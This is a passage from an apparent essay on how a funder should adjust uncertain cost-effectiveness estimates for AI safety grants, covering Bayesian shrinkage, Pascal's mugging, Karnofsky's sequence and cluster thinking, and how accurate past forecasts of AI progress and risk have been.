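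Suppose the prior is centred on the benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. About two-thirds of comparable grants would then be between a third of the benchmark and three times the benchmark. With independent errors in its three inputs, the estimate may be off by a factor of 16, or 1.21 units. If that range covers 95% of cases, the standard deviation is 1.21 ÷ 1.96 = 0.62. The analyst should then move

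0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.62²) = 0.394

of the way from the prior to her estimate. That gives 0.394 × 2.602 = 1.025 units, so the grant is about 11 times as good as the benchmark.

The table repeats this for larger errors and for a prior twice as wide. The middle row assumes that the three errors are always in the same direction, and the last row allows for further doubts about the calculation.

| Error in the estimate, in log units | Prior of 0.5 units | Prior of 1 unit |
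|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 11 times | 76 times |
| 1.07 | 2.9 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 1.8 times | 6.3 times |

The foundation's assumption about how much grants vary therefore matters a lot. With the smallest error, doubling the width of the prior leaves the grant looking seven times better.

These figures are medians, and the averages are higher. Without a prior, an error of 0.62 units would give an average of about 1,100 times the benchmark, and an error of 1.5 units would give about 156,000 times. With the narrower prior, the averages are 16 and 3.3 times the benchmark, so stating more uncertainty no longer makes the grant look better.

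Shrinking the estimate towards the benchmark can't make the grant look worse than the benchmark, because the result always lies between the benchmark and the original, higher estimate. The ranking could reverse only if the foundation expected typical AI safety grants to do less good than the benchmark. The centre of its prior would have to be below 2% of the benchmark if the error were 0.62, but just over half the benchmark would be low enough if the error were 1.5. A log scale also can't represent negative values, so the foundation has to consider separately whether safety work might do harm.

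More evidence reduces the shrinkage. Karnofsky puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If a second, independent calculation also gave 400, the error would fall from 0.62 to 0.44 units, and the adjusted figure would rise from 11 to about 30.

### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also applied the formula to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an absurd promise that is too large to ignore. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) retells a version in which a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that the stranger will deliver, so the offer is worth 100 expected days. He values his wallet at one day, so he hands it over.

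A larger offer can offset a severe discount, which is a common response to an uncertain estimate. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, if Pascal assumes a 99.99% chance that the whole argument is wrong, the stranger can multiply the offer by 10,000 and restore the original expected value.

Karnofsky assumes a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, measured in units of how much one's actions usually vary in value. Someone claims that an action is worth X. The claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives

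(X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, larger promises are worth less, so the mugger can't win by raising his offer.

This result depends heavily on the normal prior, which has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible under it. The chance that an action is worth at least 10 standard deviations more than average is less than one in 10²³. Real efforts to do good vary more than that. The campaign that eradicated smallpox saved many millions of lives, and a prior that practically rules out such successes is a bad one. If the chance of exceeding X fell only as 1/X², the chance of exceeding 10 would be one in 100.

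The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments on GiveWell's post, arguing that the cost-effectiveness of health programmes doesn't follow a normal or log-normal distribution. Some programmes do harm, while others save nearly as much money as they cost, so the good they do per dollar has no upper limit. Karnofsky still thought these distributions were reasonable approximations and that most of his argument didn't depend on them.

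The formula also assumes that the error grows with the claim. If the error is instead fixed on the log scale used for the $10 million grant, an estimate of 400 times the benchmark shrinks to 11 times and an estimate of 40,000 times shrinks to about 65 times, so the larger estimate is still larger after the adjustment. A funder who thinks that larger claims deserve less weight must believe that their errors are larger even in log units. That is plausible for a claim from a stranger in an alley but less obvious for a careful estimate of a large effect.

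Russell shows that allowing for one's own mistakes doesn't fully protect against muggers. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart, so the true chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for Pascal's guess and offers just enough to make the trade look worth 1.5 wallets. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is actually worth 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 10,000 times as much, and the offer is actually worth about 7,500 wallets.

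So Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem relatively honest and accept offers from the most suspicious ones. This absurd-sounding plan follows from shrinkage, which raises surprisingly low estimates as well as lowering high ones. Russell also finds that in a more realistic version the discount is always finite, so Pascal should still accept a large enough offer.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky no longer needs an infinitesimal probability to justify refusing Pascal's mugger. He treats the expected-value calculation as one model among several and gives each model less weight the more uncertain it is. Another model might be the observation that giving money to strangers who make wild promises rarely turns out well. If the calculation could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude, it barely changes the combined answer. He wants to be someone who would pay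 $1 for a reliable chance of saving an astronomical number of lives but would refuse a stranger who merely claims to offer one.

### Where would a funder get the prior?

Christian Smith, who was once mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, thinks this correction assumes knowledge that nobody has. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that it may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of what happened afterwards, but most donors have neither. A prior built from guesses looks rigorous, but in his view "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". For example, when estimating the chance that someone will emulate a human brain on a computer in his lifetime, he might start with one in 10,000, switch to one in 100, and settle on one in 1,000 as a compromise.

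Christian Smith also doubts that Karnofsky's own method is Bayesian. Karnofsky writes that trying to formalise his prior can make it less accurate than his gut feeling, since he can only include what he can name and justify. Smith argues that if Karnofsky really had a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation, however poorly justified the prior was. On this view, Karnofsky's method is closer to ordinary critical thinking.

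A reader named David Barry illustrated the size of the problem in a comment on the 2011 essay. Suppose a published estimate puts the cost of saving a life by treating a parasitic disease at $100, and that this is in the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, a typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they span only a factor of 10, a typical one spends about $260. Reasonable people could hold either view, and their expectations for a new charity would differ by a factor of 17.

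Nobody has the data to settle how wide a prior for AI safety grants should be. But a foundation that takes the figure of 400 at face value is also making an assumption, that a grant 400 times as good as the benchmark is no more surprising than one that equals it. A rough prior is easier to defend. The foundation still shouldn't report the adjusted figure as precisely as 10.6, and it should check whether a prior twice as wide would change its decision. Amodei took a similar view in the discussion, saying that the mathematics was there to show that raw estimates mislead and that using it for precise adjustments would be much harder.

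Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism, argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse. He recommended giving each input a range, simulating the results, and ranking programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th. GiveWell rejected that rule in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), arguing that it already adjusts the inputs, so penalizing the final figure would count the same doubt twice.

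GiveWell's adjustments for uncertain evidence can be large. A long-running study found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, partly because nobody has replicated the result. It keeps 74% of the measured effect for vitamin A supplements and makes almost no change for preventive malaria drugs, where several good trials agree. GiveWell prefers to adjust the estimated effect of a treatment rather than the final cost-effectiveness figure because its staff have a better sense of what treating worms could plausibly do to someone's income than of how cost-effective the whole programme should be.

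GiveWell also found that it had trusted some estimates too much. Its model cut the value of bednets by 59% in Chad because of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The resistance tests are so noisy that results in many countries range from 0% to 100%. The gap between the two countries was probably mostly noise, and it may have diverted money from Chad.

Haber's rule also fails to account for how unusual such a good grant would be, because a low percentile only penalises uncertainty. For the $10 million grant, the 20th percentile of the estimate is about 120 times the benchmark with an error of 0.62 units, and about 22 times with an error of 1.5. Shrinkage with the narrower prior gives much lower values, 11 and 1.8 times the benchmark.

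GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it almost never observes the true values. titotal doubts that the adjustments go far enough. To him, GiveWell still seems to assess each programme separately, without accounting for how it selects among them. If one programme remains much more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny, the more uncertain one still has an unfair advantage.

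An AI safety funder can only partly copy GiveWell's method, because she can't judge how much risk doubling the field would remove any better than she can judge how good the whole grant is. She can shrink either that input or the final answer, but she shouldn't shrink both.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Even a discounted estimate can dominate a decision if it is large enough. In Karnofsky's 2014 essay for GiveWell, the sequence thinker funds space colonisation research instead of vaccines because its estimated value is still higher after all her discounts.

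The cluster thinker also does the calculations. He counts the vaccine charity's good result as strong evidence because he thinks it is unlikely to be badly wrong, and the space charity's better result as only weak evidence in its favour. The vaccine charity also seems better run, experts prefer it, and charities like it have a better record. He trusts all of these signs more than the space calculation, so he funds the vaccines.

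Sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers disagree about whether an uncertain calculation may outweigh everything else. A cluster thinker gives an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. When a calculation is solid enough, both reach the same decision.

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because a single error can undermine a long chain of reasoning. He cites an argument for signing up for cryonics that depends on ten propositions, each assigned a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them really has a chance of one in 100,000, or if a necessary step is missing, the conclusion is hopelessly wrong. He also says that good forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one outlier determine the result. If one model's output differs from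 the others by a factor of ten billion, the cause is probably a coding error.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that people should recognize the limits of their own judgment. A drunk person who has found a clever reason to jump off a roof shouldn't respond by cutting the expected benefit by 90%, because he chose that figure with the same impaired judgment. He should refuse to act on strange conclusions until he is sober. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of this applies to nearly everyone.

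Karnofsky also makes a strong case for sequence thinking. It forces people to state their assumptions so that others can challenge those assumptions, helps people notice when one problem is far bigger than another, and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would reject. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking than cluster thinking. He admits that he was slow to accept several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some views about the worst global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He investigates with sequence thinking and usually makes the final choice with cluster thinking.

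The most serious objection is that a cap on the weight of an argument ignores real differences in scale. Karnofsky acknowledges that his method could give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". Suppose a cause has a 10% chance of being 1,000 times as good as the alternative and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is 100 times the alternative's, but a funder who caps every advantage at tenfold would count the 1,000 as 10 and see the two as equal. A reader, Jonah S., had raised this problem in 2011. If the best opportunities are many orders of magnitude better than the rest, finding the right order of magnitude matters most, and unaided intuition is bad at it.

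Shrinkage is a partial answer because it reduces an estimate according to its error, without a fixed cap. A funder who can show that a large estimate is reliable can keep most of it. A cap is cruder but may still be sensible when nobody can estimate the error.

In AI policy, the distinction matters most for drastic proposals. For example, a funder might be deciding whether to back a law that would stop companies from training AI systems above a certain size. A sequence thinker might multiply a 10% risk of catastrophe by the share of that risk the law would remove, and find that the benefit exceeds almost any economic cost. A cluster thinker would do the same calculation, but would also ask how similar bans have worked in other industries, whether people with different views of the risk would support this one, and whether the law would still look good if the true risk were 1%.

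Karnofsky argues that the worse an action's immediate harm, the stronger the case for its distant benefits has to be. By that standard, a rule that only requires companies to report safety tests needs a less solid calculation than a ban. But the cluster thinker relies on experience and conventional wisdom, which may be poor guides to a technology without close precedents. If the 10% is right, treating it as one modest consideration among five would be a disastrous mistake.

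### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Shrinkage deals with noise in an estimate, but not with model uncertainty, the chance that the calculation has the wrong structure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to account for the problem when someone calculates that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Let A mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound, and X that the disaster happens. Then

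P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A risk report usually supplies only P(X given A). Suppose an AI developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance that a new system will cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster would then be 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a billion would make almost no difference. To lower the total, the developer has to make a mistake less likely or less dangerous, for example by having outsiders check the argument or by keeping a second, unrelated safeguard.

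The same formula lowers extreme estimates of benefit. Suppose an analyst calculates that a grant will save a million lives, but there is only a 1% chance that her calculation has the right structure. If it doesn't, there is no particular reason to expect the grant to save anyone, so the expected benefit falls to 10,000 lives. In the developer's case, a mistake left a real danger in place, whereas here a mistake removes the reason to expect a benefit.

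People who confuse these cases can reach absurd conclusions. Karnofsky describes someone who hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ future lives and feels too unsure to assign the claim a probability below one in a million. She concludes that the donation saves at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. Her uncertainty about the claim has led her to near-certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly good. If she gave every far-fetched possibility at least a one-in-a-million chance, the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities could add up to more than 100%.

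Karnofsky criticised Ord and his colleagues' method in 2011 for a related reason. Even a seemingly cautious assumption, such as a 90% chance that an argument is flawed, cuts an estimate only tenfold, which may be far too little if the claim is extreme. Ord answered that the method was consistent with Bayesian probability and that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for such cases. Ord seems right about the developer's problem, where the argument is either sound or not. Karnofsky's warning applies better to the grant, where the analyst could easily assume a 50% chance that the calculation is sound because she has no idea what the chance is.

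### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Better estimates won't resolve every case. Suppose someone knows for certain that an action has a one-in-ten-billion chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Standard decision theory still recommends giving up something valuable for that chance if the possible benefit is large enough and value has no upper limit. Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism, and some defend it. Russell separates this problem from the practical one of judging small probabilities.

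The best argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems clearly better than saving 1,000 for certain. Lowering the chance by another 1% of its current value and multiplying the number of people by 1,000 again also seems like an improvement. After about 2,300 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in ten billion. Someone who accepts every step, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer this gamble to saving 1,000 people for certain. To avoid that conclusion, she has to name a step at which a slightly lower chance outweighs saving 1,000 times as many people, and any step she names looks arbitrary.

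Opponents can reply that the conclusion is less believable than the claim that every step is an improvement. The 1,000 people will die, and the gamble will almost certainly achieve nothing. The usual reason to follow expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but nobody will make ten billion decisions like this one. A person who accepts every such gamble will almost certainly give up real benefits all her life and never win. Some opponents therefore recommend ignoring probabilities below a threshold, and others think value has an upper limit.

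Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also creates problems, because if ten billion people each ignore a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a disaster, together they may cause one. If value has a limit, then once enough people are at stake, saving another billion hardly matters, which few people who worry about extinction would accept. Both sides therefore have to accept something that looks wrong, and neither has a decisive argument.

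The case for the $10 million grant doesn't depend on this dispute. The grant has an estimated one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people routinely pay to avoid risks that small, for instance by insuring their homes against fire. On the same assumptions, a $1,000 donation would have a one-in-100-million chance, but it would be part of a joint effort with a much larger chance of success. The dispute matters more to a funder who would back a project because it might benefit trillions of future people, even though it has almost no chance of working.

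## How accurate have such estimates been when checked?

Forecasts of AI progress are the closest thing AI safety funders have to a record of estimates checked against outcomes. Many of the forecasts in the largest set were made in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who included superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate, forecast 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

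Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
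| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The surprising speed at which language models improved explains most of each result. If we treat the four results as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by something like 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

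Superforecasters and experts both expected faster progress on climate technology than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

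### Newer forecasts

Forecasts from a survey for 2025 were more accurate, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results at the end of the year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
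| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters mostly came from the audience of a newsletter about AI. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. They also forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast about three, so we can't tell how much of their success came from knowing the subject and how much from the easier task. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

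The forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. A funder mostly cares about effects, so she should give more weight to the row for revenue than to the row for FrontierMath.

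Benjamin Todd (2026) looked back over the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things that leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd includes his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so they aren't a random sample,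 but he includes accurate ones too. For example, he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

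Some of his forecasts were for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Asking the same people repeatedly should show who changes their mind and whether they were right to. Some of the panel's early forecasts already look too low. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

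Panel members have since raised their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for the second time in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. Most people changed their rating by less than a point.

Some forecasts can't be checked for decades. The median expert on the panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it arrives this century, and the superforecasters expect it in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median in large surveys of AI researchers fell from 2061 to 2047 between a survey published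 in 2018 and one in 2023. The 2023 median was 24 years away, and the paper leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or just followed an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

### Base rates and trends

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

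The choice of questions favored both rules. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so predicting "no change" worked very well for them, though it would have been badly wrong on the questions about AI benchmarks.

Forecasters who rely on base rates have to choose which past cases to use. One participant reported that many of the superforecasters suspected in 2022 that AI was in another period of hype, like earlier ones that had ended in disappointment. Past AI booms are a reasonable reference class, but so are the previous few years of benchmark scores, which turned out to be a much better guide.

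Todd describes a subtler version of the same problem. In early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This shrinkage toward the old trend was a sensible response to a year of data, but it made his forecasts too low.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon look as if they relied on the old trend too. On April 20, 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, then after 8.4 months it will be

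1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours.

If the AI time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as it did in 2024 and early 2025, the answer is 7.9 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Todd had predicted 6 hours for the end of the year and says that seems on track.

Forecasters who extend the recent trend still have to choose where it starts and what scale to draw it on. FrontierMath shows how much these choices matter. The best score at the end of 2024 was either 2% or 24%, depending on whether we count OpenAI's newly announced o3 model. A year later it was about 40%. We can extend the line in percentage points or in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. In odds, a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as a rise from 10% to about 18%. The table below gives the resulting forecasts for September 2026.

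| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in odds, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 90% |
| 24% | 52% | 54% |

The actual score was 94%. All four lines came closer than Todd's 32%, though they start from a score he hadn't seen. They range from 52% to 90%, so a forecaster would have had to use judgment to choose among them. Todd says that he underrated how steady progress looks on a log scale, and that his forecasts improved once he corrected this.

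Predictions about AI's forecasting ability offer a cleaner comparison between a trend and people's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute instead extrapolated the trend on ForecastBench, its test of forecasts about real events. AI systems had cut their Brier score from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, so at that rate AI would need a little over a year to catch up. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave a projected date of November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

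AI had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. So the trend line's date was about four months too late, Silver was wrong by many years, and Cowen was right without using a trend line. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts in the comparison were frozen, while superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts in teams and update them. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but teams do forecast better than individuals.

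*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports another close contest, in which ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin small enough to be due to luck.

People can also extrapolate too boldly. *AI 2027*, whose model assumed that progress would accelerate, included many predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical ones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That is impressive compared with the 2022 tournament, but even *AI 2027* was too cautious about how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest one would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

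People who extended trends also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Many forecasters in the 2025 survey assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Part of their error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion.

This gives a funder a reason to start with the recent trend when she forecasts something measured often, such as a benchmark score. The 1,000 researchers who estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem had no trend to extend, because AI had solved none, so they had to rely on judgment. Their median estimate now looks about 28 years too late.

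### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to catastrophe?

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions did not show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and participants' estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

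Superforecasters had lower estimates of AI risk than the experts and also underestimated AI progress by more. The progress since 2022 counts against their 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, but only up to a point. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 38% chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI this century, and a 1% chance that it then causes extinction. If recent progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain, her estimate rises to 1%, which is still below the experts' median of 3%. It can't go higher unless she also raises the chance that such AI causes extinction, and no benchmark score has tested that number.

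If she had instead started with a 5% chance of powerful AI and a 7.6% chance that such AI would cause extinction, the same news would raise her estimate of extinction risk from 0.38% to 7.6%, well above the experts' estimates. So a foundation needs a forecaster's reasoning as well as her final number to judge how much the last four years should change her estimate.

The next large group of tournament questions, which resolves in 2030, is also mostly about progress. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

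Funders also tend to ask a different type of question from those that have been scored, such as how the chance of catastrophe would change if they paid for a testing standard. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls this a conditional forecast and lists it among the kinds of question on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters perform. People's conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a foundation that makes a grant never sees what would have happened without it.

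### Checks on the estimates behind projects

In 2022 Open Philanthropy published a review of 743 predictions its staff had made while investigating grants, such as whether a grantee would reach a certain goal by a certain date. Overall, events happened about as often as the staff's probabilities implied. But the staff were only modestly good at telling which predictions would come true. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.217, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

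The predictions were holistic judgments, and the review had no formula to compare them with, though an equal-weight score from a few facts about each grant would have taken almost no effort to add. The predictions also covered only grants under serious consideration, so they can't show whether staff were right about the applicants they turned away early.

GiveWell has started to publish "lookbacks", which check an explicit model more directly by comparing what GiveWell expected of a grant with what the charity went on to do. Suppose GiveWell had expected a charity to vaccinate children for $40 each, and the charity did it for $20. The estimated cost of saving a life would fall by half, but the number of deaths each vaccination prevents would still come from the model. A lookback can therefore correct the cost and the number of people reached while leaving the most uncertain input unchanged.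 Similarly, an AI safety foundation could learn that a training programme cost less per student than expected, but still not know how much each student contributes to AI safety.

The largest check on written estimates is Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), which uses data on 2,062 public investment projects, including dams, railways, bridges and roads. On average, the projects cost more and delivered smaller benefits than their planners had estimated. Rail projects did especially badly, with costs about 40% higher than planned and benefits about a third lower.

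Both errors make a project look better than it is, so they compound. If planners estimate that a railway will produce $1.50 of benefit for each dollar spent, typical errors reduce this to

1.50 × 0.67 ÷ 1.40 ≈ $0.72,

and the railway loses money for the public. If the errors had been as likely to go one way as the other, the planners would have backed some bad railways by accident. With errors like these, they will back bad railways regularly.

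Analysts can also use a record of past errors to correct new estimates. If rail projects usually cost 40% more than estimated, an analyst can add 40% to the next estimate. This requires data from many finished projects, which AI safety funders mostly lack.

Flyvbjerg and Bester compared estimates with outcomes, and their study shows that an explicit model written by a project's supporters will probably reflect their optimism. The foundation should remember this when it takes inputs from an applicant's own proposal. The study doesn't show that intuition is more accurate, because it had no comparison group of experienced officials who chose projects without any calculation. Such officials might have chosen worse, and people who want to build a railway are optimistic about it whether or not they use a model.

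### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They say forecasters can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the estimate from a theory, or citing their own forecasting record.

Insurers use past cases to price car insurance. If they chose a somewhat different group of drivers as their reference class, their estimates might change by 20%, an error they can tolerate. People who estimate AI risk have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

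A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger, and can work out how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable theory of either.

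The estimates therefore rest on judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might engage in, with hardly any quantitative models.

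#### Could a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks will never be found out. In their example, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. A 95% chance of seeing F outscore G would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

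The numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides a tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, as forecasters in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel, and by the same reasoning about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with less than a 1% chance, only about 1,000 would be needed, since G would expect ten of the events to happen and F about five.

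Larger exaggerations are even easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If she did this on 300 independent questions, she would expect three of the events to happen. If her estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. We could therefore learn a good deal about who exaggerates by asking forecasters a few hundred questions about whether rare events will happen within a year.

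Nobody has yet built such a record for the people whose AI forecasts get quoted. Even if someone did, it might not show much about the accuracy of those forecasts, because a person who is good at judging the chance of a dam failure may have no insight into AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. This argument is stronger than their one about the trillion forecasts.

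They also suspect that the way forecasts are scored pushes estimates up. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong can receive an unlimited penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of her range. A footnote gives a more careful version, in which such rules reward her for reporting the average of the probabilities she finds plausible, which can be much higher than the median. However, the average is the figure an expected-value calculation needs.

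#### What the defenders say

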